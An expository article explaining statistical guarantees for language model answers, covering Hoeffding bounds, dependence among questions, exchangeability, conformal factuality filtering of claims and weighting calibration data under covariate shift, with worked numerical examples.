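# Statistical guarantees that language model answers are correct, without i.i.d. samples

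## What a correctness certificate claims, and where i.i.d. sampling enters

A correctness certificate for a language model is a procedure together with a proof that, under specified assumptions, a specified kind of error stays below a stated level with a stated probability. A model's false answers often read just like its true ones. A benchmark score measures how a model did on questions that have already been graded. A certificate also covers ungraded questions, so it needs an assumption about how they relate to the graded ones.

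The textbook assumption is that the questions are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from the same distribution and that knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others. This assumption keeps the proofs short, but real users rarely produce such questions. Statisticians have been working out how much of the guarantee still holds under weaker assumptions.

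Suppose a company's service uses a language model to answer factual questions about encyclopedia articles. The company collects 1,000 questions, has the model answer them, and gives each answer a correctness label of right or wrong. The label may come from a person, a reference answer or another model. Eighty answers are labeled wrong. The company wants an upper bound on the error rate its users will encounter.

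*Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) points out that an exact match with a reference answer is a poor test of correctness, because an answer can be worded in many valid ways. It instead counts an answer as correct if the reference answer follows logically from it. The arithmetic below assumes the grades are correct, and a grader's mistakes carry over into any certificate that relies on those grades.

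### The error, the probability and the time

The company could mean several things by "error rate". The simplest is the overall error rate, which is the probability that the model answers a new question from the same source incorrectly.

If the system may abstain (decline to answer), the company may care more about selective risk, the share of wrong answers among the questions the system answers. Suppose the system declines the 400 questions on which it seems least certain, and 18 of its answers to the other 600 are wrong. Selective risk in this sample is 18/600, or 3%, and the answer rate is 60%. A system can lower its selective risk by answering very few questions, so selective risk isn't very informative without the answer rate.

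Other certificates bound the chance that an output fails as a whole. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) samples candidate answers from the model until a calibrated rule stops it, and guarantees that the resulting set contains at least one acceptable answer with probability 1 − α. Since the set might contain five candidates with only one acceptable answer, which the reader still has to identify, a 90% guarantee for the set is much weaker than a 90% guarantee for a single answer. A related kind of certificate applies to a text after a procedure has deleted doubtful claims, and guarantees that everything left is correct with probability 1 − α.

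The meaning of a guarantee also depends on what its probability is over. The procedure of Lee and colleagues uses a set of graded questions, the calibration set, to pick a rule for abstaining. For a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, the rule's selective risk is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of possible calibration sets lead to a rule that errs on no more than 10% of answered questions. A company with one of the remaining sets gets a rule that errs more often, and its data may not reveal this.

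These guarantees are marginal, meaning that they hold on average over questions, so neither level applies to the particular question a user has typed or to a particular group of questions. Suppose nine questions in ten are about well-known subjects, where the model errs 4% of the time, and the tenth is about an obscure one, where it errs 44% of the time. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.08. A bound of 0.119 on that rate is true but nearly useless to somebody who asks only about obscure subjects. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies such guarantees to several models debating a question, lists this among its limitations.

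A standard bound applies at a sample size that the company fixed in advance. If the company recomputes the bound after every batch of grades and stops once it likes the result, it has many chances to get lucky, and the stated 95% no longer applies. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating models on a subset of a question pool, starts from the observation that earlier procedures can lose their advertised validity when they update an interval and use it to decide when to stop. Certificates that remain valid under such repeated checking are called anytime-valid. They usually rely on supermartingales, which are running quantities whose expected next value is no larger than the present one.

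### The i.i.d. baseline

Write Xᵢ = 1 if the answer to question i is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let p be the error rate of the source. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the observed rate falls short of p by t or more:

P(p − observed rate ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 20 / (2n)). For n = 1,000 this is 0.039, so the company can report an upper bound of 0.08 + 0.039 = 0.119 with 95% confidence. The 95% means that over repeated draws of 1,000 questions, at least 95% of the bounds computed this way lie above p. A two-sided interval, which also bounds p from below, needs a wider margin of 0.043.

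The proof uses independence and identical distribution at different steps. For any positive s, the probability of a large shortfall is at most e^(−snt) times the expected value of exp(s·Σ(p − Xᵢ)). Independence makes this expected value equal to a product of expectations, one per question. Without independence, this step is not justified, and the rest of the proof depends on it. Identical distribution gives every Xᵢ the same mean p, and each Xᵢ lies between 0 and 1, so each factor is at most exp(s²/8). Multiplying the n factors and choosing s = 4t gives the bound exp(−2nt²).

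Identical distribution lets the company apply the bound to future questions. If the questions are independent but question i has its own error probability pᵢ, the same proof still bounds the average of the pᵢ, but that average may not match the error probability of the next question. Suppose the first 500 questions came from a topic with a 2% error rate and the last 500 from one with a 14% error rate. Then 0.119 is a valid upper bound on the average, 0.08. But if users stay with the second topic, the service will err on 14% of their questions, which exceeds the bound.

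The i.i.d. condition governs how certification and deployment samples relate, and doesn't require the questions to be benign. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) makes this point for models that grade other models, noting that the distribution may contain adversarial prompts, jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and conversations of many turns. A company could certify its service on hostile questions, provided that users ask the same kinds of hostile questions in the same proportion during deployment.

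### Questions from a source, answers to a question

Chance enters twice in the example. It decides which questions the company happens to collect, and then, because a language model usually samples its words at random, it decides which answer the model gives to each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on a question as its expected score x plus noise from the sampled answer. The variance of the average over n questions is then

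(variance of x across questions + average variance of answers within a question) / n.

More answers to the same questions shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6. Two answers per question instead of one cut the total variance by a third, and adding more can't bring the reduction above two thirds. Ten answers to each of 1,000 questions then give the same variance as single answers to 2,500 different questions. Using n = 10,000 in Hoeffding's formula would give a margin of 0.012, which the data don't support.

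The question layer can include a further step, from a fixed pool of questions to the population behind it. If the company cares only about its own pool of 1,000 questions and one recorded answer to each, it has graded everything and the error rate is exactly 0.08, with no assumptions. *CELEUS* separates claims about the pool from claims about the population. When the evaluator grades part of a pool, choosing the questions at random supports a bound on the pool's error rate, even if the questions aren't i.i.d. The method assumes i.i.d. questions when it extends the bound from the pool to the population. This extension adds a Hoeffding correction that depends on the size of the pool, so grading more of the same pool doesn't reduce it.

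### How real use breaks the assumption

Errors on follow-up questions can be dependent. A model that has confused two people with the same name will probably get the next question about either of them wrong too. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured how strongly successive turns resemble each other in 202 conversations between people and language models, using 66 turn-level metrics. For the metrics with the strongest carry-over, 11,639 pairs of turns held about as much information as 435 independent ones. This figure is extreme because those metrics are running totals, so each value includes earlier turns by construction. For a metric of how far the text moves from one turn to the next, the equivalent figure was 10,394. None of the metrics was a correctness label, so the study gives reason to check for dependence among errors but doesn't establish how large it is.

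Dialogue can also change the error rate, which violates the assumption of identical distribution. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three clinical benchmarks, presenting the possible answers over successive turns instead of all at once. Accuracy and the rate of abstention when offered a wrong suggestion fell by up to 30% on average, and by as much as 65% in some models. A bound computed from single-turn questions would be unreliable for conversations like these.

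Users also react to the answers they read, so a model's mistakes can change the mix of questions it receives. If a model errs on 8% of opening questions, and each wrong answer prompts two follow-ups on which it errs half the time, then a hundred opening questions produce about 116 answers and 16 errors, a rate of 14%. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats such feedback, changing retrieval sources and model updates as normal in deployed systems, and proposes to model the whole interaction as a dependent process. Xie argues for this approach without measuring these effects, but it is hard to think of a popular service that has none of them.

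The answer layer has its own version of the problem. Ask a model the same question twenty times from scratch, and the answers are independent given the question. Some systems save computation by generating the opening steps of the reasoning once and branching from there. If the shared prefix contains a mistake, all twenty answers may inherit it. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, model this with a hidden state, drawn once per batch, that sets the chances for every sample in it. If any two samples have correlation ρ, the average of n samples is as variable as the average of

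n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows this levels off at 1/ρ. They did not measure ρ for shared prefixes, so how much branching costs in practice remains open.

### Fifty articles instead of a thousand questions

The same formula applies to questions that come in groups. Suppose the company's 1,000 questions were 20 questions on each of 50 articles, and the model got either all 20 questions on an article right or all 20 wrong. Then ρ = 1 within an article, and each article counts as a single observation. The 80 errors come from 4 of the 50 articles. The observed error rate is still 0.08, but the margin is now √(ln 20 / 100), or about 0.17, and the upper bound rises from 0.119 to about 0.25.

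The old margin of 0.039 would be too small. If the true error rate is 12%, the bound with that margin falls below the true rate whenever 4 or fewer of the 50 articles go wrong. This happens about 27% of the time, so the bound would hold about 73% of the time rather than the 95% the company would claim.

Perfect agreement within articles is the worst case. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a critique of error bars that rely on the central limit theorem, models a milder case in which each group of questions has its own success rate, scattered around the model's overall rate. With ρ = 0.1 inside each article, the average over the 1,000 questions would have the same variance as an average over about 345 independent ones. However, 345 can't be used in Hoeffding's formula, because the proof requires independence, not just a matching variance. It is safe to treat the 50 article averages as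 the data instead. They lie between 0 and 1 and are independent if the company drew the articles independently, so the margin of 0.17 holds however strongly the answers within an article depend on each other, though it is wider than necessary when that dependence is weak.

The correction matters on existing benchmarks. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models with and without correcting for groups of questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, equivalent to having about one-ninth as many questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. An analyst would have had to check to know which case applied.

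### Exchangeability

Exchangeability, a weaker condition than i.i.d., covers some of these situations. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its items does not change its joint distribution. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but some exchangeable sequences are not i.i.d., such as answers that share a randomly drawn reasoning prefix. Suppose the model draws a good or bad prefix with equal probability, then samples many answers from it, each wrong with probability 0.02 after the good prefix and 0.5 after the bad one. The answers are exchangeable because their order makes no difference, but they are not independent. Any one answer is wrong with probability 0.26, but if the first is wrong, the second is wrong with probability 0.48, because the first error is evidence of the bad prefix.

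Hoeffding's bound fails here. A thousand answers from the good prefix contain about 20 errors and give an upper bound near 0.06, but the error rate over fresh prefixes is 0.26. More samples from the same prefix would only bring the bound closer to that prefix's own error rate, about 0.02.

Exchangeability implies that, when each item has a numerical score, a new item's score is equally likely to take any position among the earlier ones, ties aside. Conformal prediction uses this fact to set its thresholds. Quach and colleagues state the classical theorem, which needs only exchangeability and gives one probability averaged over both the calibration data and the new question. They assume i.i.d. data for their own two-level guarantee, which separates the chance of drawing unrepresentative calibration data from the error on new questions.

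## Exchangeability: filtering the claims in a factual answer

Split conformal prediction uses this fact about ranks to set a threshold. Suppose the company has 99 calibration questions and a scoring rule that gives high scores when the model did badly. A new question passes if its score is at or below the threshold. The company wants this to happen with probability at least 0.9, so it sets α = 0.1 and uses the 90th smallest of the 99 scores as the threshold.

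Suppose there are no ties, so that the new score has a rank from 1 (the smallest) to 100 among all the scores. If its rank is 90 or less, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so the 90th smallest calibration score lies above it and the question passes. The question fails at any higher rank, because at least 90 calibration scores then lie below the new one. Exchangeability makes all 100 ranks equally likely, so the question passes with probability 90/100. Ties can only raise this probability.

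With n calibration questions, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The new question then passes with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1). The "+ 1" counts the new question, and it matters when n is small. At α = 0.1 with 10 calibration questions, k is 10. If the threshold were the 9th smallest score instead, a new question would pass only 9 times in 11, or 82% of the time. With 8 calibration questions, k is 9, but there is no 9th score, so the company needs at least 9 calibration questions to claim a guarantee at this α.

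The proof uses exchangeability once, to make the ranks equally likely. It never multiplies probabilities, the step for which Hoeffding's inequality needed independence. The proof also requires the company to fix the scoring rule before looking at the calibration grades. If the company tuned the rule on those 99 questions, their scores would tend to look better than the new question's score, and the ranks would no longer be equally likely. "Split" refers to using separate data to tune the rule and to set the threshold.

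The argument still holds when the draws are dependent. Suppose the company shuffles a pool of 100 questions and grades the first 99. The draws are dependent because no question can come up twice. The last question still fails only if its score is among the ten highest in the pool, and because the order is random, the probability of that is one in ten.

Likewise, when answers share a randomly drawn reasoning prefix, the guarantee holds for the next answer from that prefix, whichever one the model drew, but not for an answer from a new prefix. If the company has 20 questions on each of 50 articles and the next question concerns a new article, the 1,001 scores aren't exchangeable. Picking one question at random from each article fixes this, provided the articles are exchangeable with the new one. The company then has 50 scores and uses the 46th smallest, which gives a guarantee of 46/51, or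 just over 90%.

The 0.9 is averaged over calibration sets, so a particular threshold can do worse. If the questions are also i.i.d. and the scores have no ties, the true pass rate for a threshold calibrated on 99 questions has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and a pass rate of 87% would not be unusual.

### From a threshold to a shorter answer

Conformal prediction traditionally returns a set of possible answers, which is awkward for free text because the number of possible texts has no limit. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids listing the set. It counts an answer as correct if the reference knowledge entails it, meaning that the answer follows logically from the reference. Each answer then represents the set of all statements that entail it, and the answer is correct exactly when that set contains the reference. "She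 was born in Austria" represents a larger set than "She was born in Graz in 1871", because more statements entail it. Making an answer vaguer, for example by deleting claims, therefore enlarges the prediction set.

First, a language model splits each calibration answer into separate claims. A scoring function gives each claim a confidence score, and a person grades each claim as true or false. The procedure then finds each answer's cutoff, the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims. If the filter keeps claims that score strictly above the threshold, the cutoff is the highest score of any false claim in the answer. An answer without false claims gets the lowest possible cutoff.

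Here is an invented biography of a botanist, with confidence scores between 0 and 1.

| Claim | Confidence score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist | 0.97 | true |
| She was born in Austria | 0.90 | true |
| She taught in Graz | 0.78 | true |
| She was born in 1871 | 0.62 | false |
| She wrote a book on mosses | 0.40 | true |

The cutoff is 0.62, the lowest threshold that removes the false birth year. If this were one of 99 calibration answers, it would add 0.62 to the list of cutoffs. The company sorts the list and uses the 90th smallest cutoff as its threshold.

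Suppose that threshold is 0.70 and the biography is a new answer that nobody has graded. The filter keeps the first three claims, which are all true, and deletes the false birth year and a true claim about the book. If the birth year had scored 0.75, the filter would have kept it, and the filtered answer would have contained a false claim. By the rank argument, on average, at most one new answer in ten has a cutoff above the threshold, so at least 90% of filtered answers contain no false claim.

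Only the answers need to be exchangeable. The claims inside an answer may depend on one another in any way, because each answer contributes one cutoff. The guarantee also holds if the confidence scores are poor, or even random. A bad scoring function gives some false claims high scores, which raises the threshold and makes the filter delete more true claims. In the extreme, the filter deletes every claim, and the empty answer counts as correct because it asserts nothing. This convention lets the procedure reach any target, as long as the calibration set is large enough for that α.

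After filtering, a language model rewrites the remaining claims as prose. The guarantee holds for the prose only if the rewriting neither adds nor removes a claim. The same assumption saves a lot of grading, because the annotator judges each claim once instead of every shortened version of the answer.

### What the first experiments found

Mohri and Hashimoto ran the procedure on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They took 50 prompts from each of three collections: FActScore, which asks for biographies; Natural Questions, which contains real Google queries; and MATH, which contains competition problems whose solution steps each count as a claim. They graded the claims themselves, after finding extensive errors in crowd workers' grades from earlier studies. GPT-4 also split and rewrote the answers. The best-performing scoring function sampled five more answers to the same prompt from GPT-4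 and counted how many supported each claim.

On biographies, only 25% to 30% of the original answers were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers from 78% to 93%. On MATH, removing only about 10% of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. Later models have long since overtaken GPT-4, which produced these answers, so the figures are a poor guide to how much a filter would delete today. The differences between tasks are more informative. The filter removed a larger share of the claims on tasks where GPT-4 made more false ones.

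Mohri and Hashimoto also checked the guarantee by splitting each set of 50 answers in half 1,000 times, setting the threshold on one half and measuring on the other. The average result was close to the target, consistent with the theorem, but results varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Part of that variation is measurement noise, since each test half held only 25 answers, but a company with a calibration set this small can still expect its threshold to miss the target by several points.

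In one example, about an athlete, the filter removed every claim, and the rewritten answer only expressed uncertainty and recommended a search engine. This counts as a success under the theorem. At the same 80% target, most biographies lost about half of their claims and remained readable. The procedure can also aim for a weaker guarantee, under which only a chosen fraction of the surviving claims must be true. With fractions between 0.7 and 0.9, the filter deleted less, but Mohri and Hashimoto judged the gains small.

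### Returning several answers instead

Conformal language modeling, by Quach and colleagues, returns a set of answers, which conformal factuality avoids doing. It rejects candidates that look too unlikely or too similar to an earlier one, and stops sampling once a score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 draws. Three thresholds control these decisions, so the method can't be calibrated by sorting a single list of cutoffs.

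The method calibrates its three thresholds by hypothesis testing. For each setting of the thresholds, it counts the calibration questions for which the set contained no acceptable answer, then computes the probability of so low a count if the true failure rate were above the tolerance. With a tolerance of 10%, a setting that never fails on 29 questions passes a test at the 5% level, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. Testing many settings makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so the method also corrects for this. It needs more than exchangeability because multiplying 0.9 by itself 29 times assumes that the questions are independent.

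Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. The average failure rate stayed within the tolerance on all three. On TriviaQA, scoring sets by the model's own probabilities instead of by the number of samples made them less than half as large, averaged over tolerances. If the model can't produce an acceptable answer in 20 tries on, say, 30% of questions, no setting can guarantee a 10% failure rate, and the method returns no usable rule. Conformal factuality doesn't have this limit, because it can always delete more claims.

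The company's choice depends on who reads the output. A set with three birthplaces may suit an editor who will check them anyway. A member of the public would probably prefer a biography that leaves the birthplace out.

### Claims that lean on other claims

Deleting claims one by one can damage an answer even if every remaining claim is true. Suppose an answer states that a train leaves at two, that the trip takes three hours, and that the train therefore arrives at five. If the filter deletes the second claim, the arrival time is still true, but nothing in the answer supports it, so a reader can't check it.

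*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. An answer is coherently factual if each claim can be deduced from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. A language model draws a graph with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. The filter gives each claim a risk score and gradually raises the risk it allows, producing a series of possible outputs from the empty one to the full answer. At every level, it also drops any claim that relies on a dropped claim. An answer's calibration score is the level at which the first output that isn't coherently factual appears. These scores are then ranked in the usual way.

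The lower bound of 1 − α again needs only exchangeability. It holds even if the graphs are wrong, as long as people grade the calibration outputs directly. The graphs affect how closely the result matches the target and how many claims survive. On MATH, with human grades, the method reached 90% coherent factuality and kept close to 80% of the claims. At 85% coherent factuality, it kept nearly 90% of them. The claim-by-claim filter fell short of its targets under the stricter definition because it was calibrated for a weaker one.

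Filtered reasoning can be free of errors and still lack the right final answer. At the 90% target, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained it, the same share as with the older filter. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also gave the filtered reasoning back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. With a 95% target, the completed solutions had an error rate of 10%, compared with 28% for the model's first attempts and 26% for completions of the older filter's output. The theorem covers only the filtered text, so its guarantee doesn't extend to the completed solutions.

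The method does not transfer easily to the company's service. When the same researchers tried to draw graphs for FActScore biographies, they got nonsensical ones with circular dependencies. A person's birth date doesn't support their profession or follow from it. The graphs are worth the effort when an answer makes an argument, but for factual answers like these, treating claims separately seems a reasonable simplification.

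### Calibration answers from another model

All of these results assume that the new answer is exchangeable with the calibration answers. Even if users keep asking the same questions, exchangeability can break if the model, its settings, any documents it receives, or the tools that split and score the claims change after calibration.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, tested this on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model receives reference text with the question. They always supplied a suitable reference, so failed searches could not affect the results. They set thresholds using either 50 calibration items from Mohri and Hashimoto, with answers written by GPT-4, or 50 questions answered by the model to be deployed. They tested three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-360M) on FActScore, 1,050 MATH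 problems and 1,000 Natural Questions.

With GPT-4's answers as calibration data, the factuality of other models' answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. For Qwen3-4B, the drop was largest on MATH. Some entailment-based scorers, which use a small specialized model to check each claim against the reference text, kept Qwen3-4B's answers at the target by deleting many more true claims. These scorers helped much less with Llama-3.2-3B, whose answers often missed the target on all three collections. SmolLM2-360M's answers also missed the target, mainly on MATH and Natural Questions.

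The failure comes from the cutoff, which was set using GPT-4's answers and so reflects how highly the scorer rates GPT-4's false claims. If the scorer rates another model's false claims more highly, more of them pass the cutoff. But the change of model may not account for the whole effect, because other conditions changed too. GPT-4 answered from memory and people graded its claims, whereas the newer models answered from a reference and another language model, gpt-5-nano, graded theirs. The warning against reusing an old calibration set still applies in practice, since a company doing so would often change several things at once as well.

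Chen and colleagues then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods. Factuality fell sharply as the proportion rose, and on MATH it dropped rapidly even at 10%. Putting the same proportion of falsehoods into the calibration answers brought factuality back to the target, as the theorem predicts, but it made the threshold so strict that many answers were left empty. When the calibration answers contained too few falsehoods, factuality stayed well below the target.

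Other studies from 2026 find the same weakness. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) describes a method that certifies the opening part of a chain of reasoning as free of errors. When a threshold calibrated on arithmetic was applied to GSM8K, a collection of math word problems, 14.8% of the certified openings contained an error, against a target of 5%. A threshold calibrated on GSM8K and applied to arithmetic happened to give an error rate near the target. That result carries no guarantee either, and a company that had tested only this direction might have wrongly concluded that thresholds transfer safely.

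Changing only a model's settings can also make the guarantee less reliable. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the questions and the model the same but varied the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, and its quantization, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory. Across eight small models and four datasets, the guarantee was substantially less reliable when calibration and deployment settings differed than tests with matching settings suggested. Operators often change such settings to cut costs, and few would think of this as deploying a different model.

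### When other agents change the answer

A model in a multi-agent system reads what other models wrote before it answers. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated models that answered multiple-choice questions alone, then placed them among peers that all gave the same wrong answer. The guarantee was for coverage, here the probability that the set of retained options includes the correct one. Across four open models, coverage fell from 90% to 74%.

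For the same questions, the models now gave the correct option a lower probability, and it often dropped out of the set. In one run, 19.8% of questions lost coverage and 3.2% gained it, for a net loss of 16.6 points. But coverage rose above 90% when the peers disagreed among themselves or were all right. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage stayed at 90% for one and fell to 61% for another.

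Recalibrating on answers given under the same peer pressure restored 90% coverage by enlarging the sets from an average of 2.4 options to 3.1 out of 4. A user doesn't learn much from a set of three options out of four, and the company would need to know in advance which conditions to recalibrate for.

Defenders of conformal prediction can reply that none of these studies contradicts the theorem, because it assumes exchangeable data and the researchers used data that weren't exchangeable. Hu and Su agree that the method works under its assumption, and *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* presents its own transfer test as a diagnosis of failure rather than a test of validity. The reply is logically correct. Recalibration on matching data repeatedly restored the target, which is good evidence that the mathematics didn't cause the failures.

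The reply is less reassuring to the company, which wants a statement about deployed answers. The company has to collect its calibration answers with the same model, settings, scorer and surrounding context as in deployment, and collect them again after any change that matters. If exchangeability fails, the filter gives no sign of it, because it still deletes claims and returns fluent text. Grading a fresh sample of 100 answers would reveal a fall from 90% to 74%, with about 26 failures instead of the expected 10. But those 100 grades would also be enough to set a new threshold, so checking exchangeability takes about as much grading as restoring it.

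Some changes are easier to correct for. If only the mix of questions has shifted, and the company knows how, it can weight the old calibration data to match the new mix. Weighting doesn't help with a model under peer pressure, because each question is as common as before and so keeps a weight of 1. The company could treat the peers' messages as part of the question, but the weights would then depend on how often each message appears in deployment. Hu and Su point out that if someone chooses the messages to mislead the model, there is no fixed frequency to estimate.

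## Changed question distributions: weighting the calibration data

Weighting the old calibration data relies on an assumption called covariate shift. The distribution of questions may change, but the model's chance of answering any given question correctly must stay the same. For the claim filter, the distribution of cutoffs for answers to any given question must also stay the same. The company therefore can't change the model or the scorer after collecting the calibration data.

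Suppose the company graded 100 answers, 80 about well-known people and 20 about obscure ones, matching the mix of its users' questions. A genealogy website then starts sending its visitors to the service, and the mix becomes 40% well-known and 60% obscure. These are the ten highest calibration cutoffs, with weights explained below.

| Cutoff | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
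|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | obscure | obscure | well-known | obscure | obscure | well-known | obscure | well-known | obscure | well-known |
| Weight | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

At a 90% target, the unweighted rule takes the 91st smallest cutoff, which is 0.70. Nine answers have higher cutoffs, 3 of the 80 about well-known people and 6 of the 20 about obscure ones. If those shares are typical, the filter will leave a false claim in 0.4 × 0.0375 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 19.5% of answers under the new mix. Coverage, here the probability that a filtered answer contains no false claim, therefore drops from about 90% to about 80%.

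### Weights for a known shift

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by giving each question x the weight

w(x) = probability of x in deployment / probability of x in calibration.

A question about a well-known person gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and one about an obscure person gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. The threshold is then the lowest cutoff v for which

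(weight of calibration answers with cutoffs at or below v) / (weight of all calibration answers + weight of the new question) ≥ 1 − α.

If every weight is 1, this is the unweighted rule again.

The calibration weights add up to 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 3 = 100. For a new question about an obscure person, the denominator is 103, so the cutoffs at or below the threshold must weigh at least 92.7 in total. The three highest cutoffs weigh 6.5 together, which leaves 93.5 for the rest, so the threshold is 0.88. For a new question about a well-known person, the denominator is 100.5 and the required weight is 90.45, so the threshold is 0.85.

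A case with one calibration question and one new question shows why the ratio is the right weight. Suppose one of the two concerns an obscure person and the other a well-known one. The new question is the obscure one with probability proportional to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the well-known one with probability proportional to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The odds are 6 to 1, which equals the ratio of their weights, 3 to 0.5. The same argument applies to n calibration questions. Given all n + 1 questions and their cutoffs, but not which one is new, each is the new one with probability proportional to its weight, instead of 1/(n + 1) as under exchangeability. The guarantee of at least 1 − α then follows as before, for any number of calibration questions, as long as the weights are right.

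The correction makes answers shorter. In the invented biography of the botanist, a threshold of 0.70 leaves three claims. At 0.88, the filter also deletes the true claim that she taught in Graz, leaving only her profession and country of birth.

Weighting also makes the calibration set less informative, because a few answers carry most of the weight. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate the effective sample size with a common rule of thumb, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 100²/200 = 50, so the company's 100 graded answers give about as much stability as 50 equally weighted ones.

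The method can fail on a question that was very rare in calibration. If the question's weight is above about 11, it alone makes up more than a tenth of the total weight, so no cutoff qualifies and the filter has to delete everything. The theorem doesn't apply to a kind of question that could never have appeared in calibration.

With only two topics, the company could avoid weights by setting a separate threshold for each. The 19th smallest of the 20 cutoffs for obscure people is 0.93, and using it as the threshold guarantees at least 19/21, or just over 90%, on questions about obscure people, whatever the mix of topics. This guarantee is stronger than the weighted one, which averages over both topics, but it deletes more and needs at least nine graded answers per topic. Weighting is more attractive when the questions don't fall into a few clear groups, but the weights are also hardest to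 find in that case.

### Estimating the weights

The company knew its weights because it could sort questions by topic and count them. Topic weights are enough if the mix of questions within each topic stays the same. If the genealogists ask about more obscure people than the earlier users did, or ask harder questions about them, the weight of 3 is wrong for many of their questions.

For more complicated shifts, Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish calibration questions from deployment questions. If the classifier gives a question probability p of coming from deployment, the question's weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant that cancels. The method needs a large sample of deployment questions. Its main appeal is that these questions need no correctness labels, since grading takes the most effort.

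"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tested weighting on 1,503 noise measurements from NASA airfoils, each described by five numbers, after artificially shifting two of the five. Over 5,000 random splits with a 90% target, average coverage was 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. The result is encouraging, though these inputs are much simpler than a paragraph of text.

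Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, consider the ratio infeasible to estimate on raw prompts because the space of possible texts is too large. They instead train the classifier on each prompt's embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. Even then, a large shift can give the new question so much weight that the prediction set includes every possible answer, so they replace that weight with a fixed one, by default the largest weight in the calibration set.

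In the two-topic example, the fixed weight would be 3, and a very unusual question would get the threshold of 0.88 instead of an empty answer. The original theorem doesn't cover this substitution, so Lin and colleagues prove separate finite-sample bounds on coverage. They report more reliable coverage than the unweighted method on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. But the embedding has to capture whatever makes questions harder, and the model's error rate can differ a lot between two questions with nearly the same meaning.

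The classifier's probabilities matter more than its classifications, because a small error in a probability near 1 can more than double the weight. For example, a probability of 0.90 gives a weight of 9, and 0.95 gives 19. *KMM-CP* (2026) lists this sensitivity as a weakness of classifier-based weights, along with erratic values where calibration and deployment questions barely overlap. It proposes choosing weights that make the averages of the two sets match in a suitable feature space, without estimating either distribution.

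Wrong weights weaken the guarantee by a bounded amount. Suppose the company believes the new mix is 60/40 when it is really 40/60. It then uses weights of 0.75 and 2 instead of 0.5 and 3, and its 90% guarantee holds for the mix it believed in. On the real mix, the guarantee drops by at most the total-variation distance between the two mixes, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Here the distance is 0.2, because the share of questions about obscure people differs by that much, so the company can only claim 70% on the real mix.

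The same 0.2 is half the average absolute error in the weights over the calibration questions, (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1)/2. This calculation assumes that the company estimated the weights on separate data. *Conformal Counterfactual Inference under Hidden Confounding* (2024) also measures the error of an estimated ratio by its average absolute difference from the true ratio.

The actual loss would usually be smaller. If the filter fails on 2% of answers about well-known people and 22% of those about obscure ones, it fails 10% of the time under the 60/40 mix and 14% under the 40/60 mix. But the company can't calculate the actual loss without the right mix, which it would have used from the start if it had known it.

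### A bound for unknown shifts

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, start from the opposite position, where nobody knows how the data have changed. The company picks a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration question before seeing the data, perhaps trusting recent questions more than old ones. The new question always gets a weight of 1. Whatever the joint distribution of the questions and answers,

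coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

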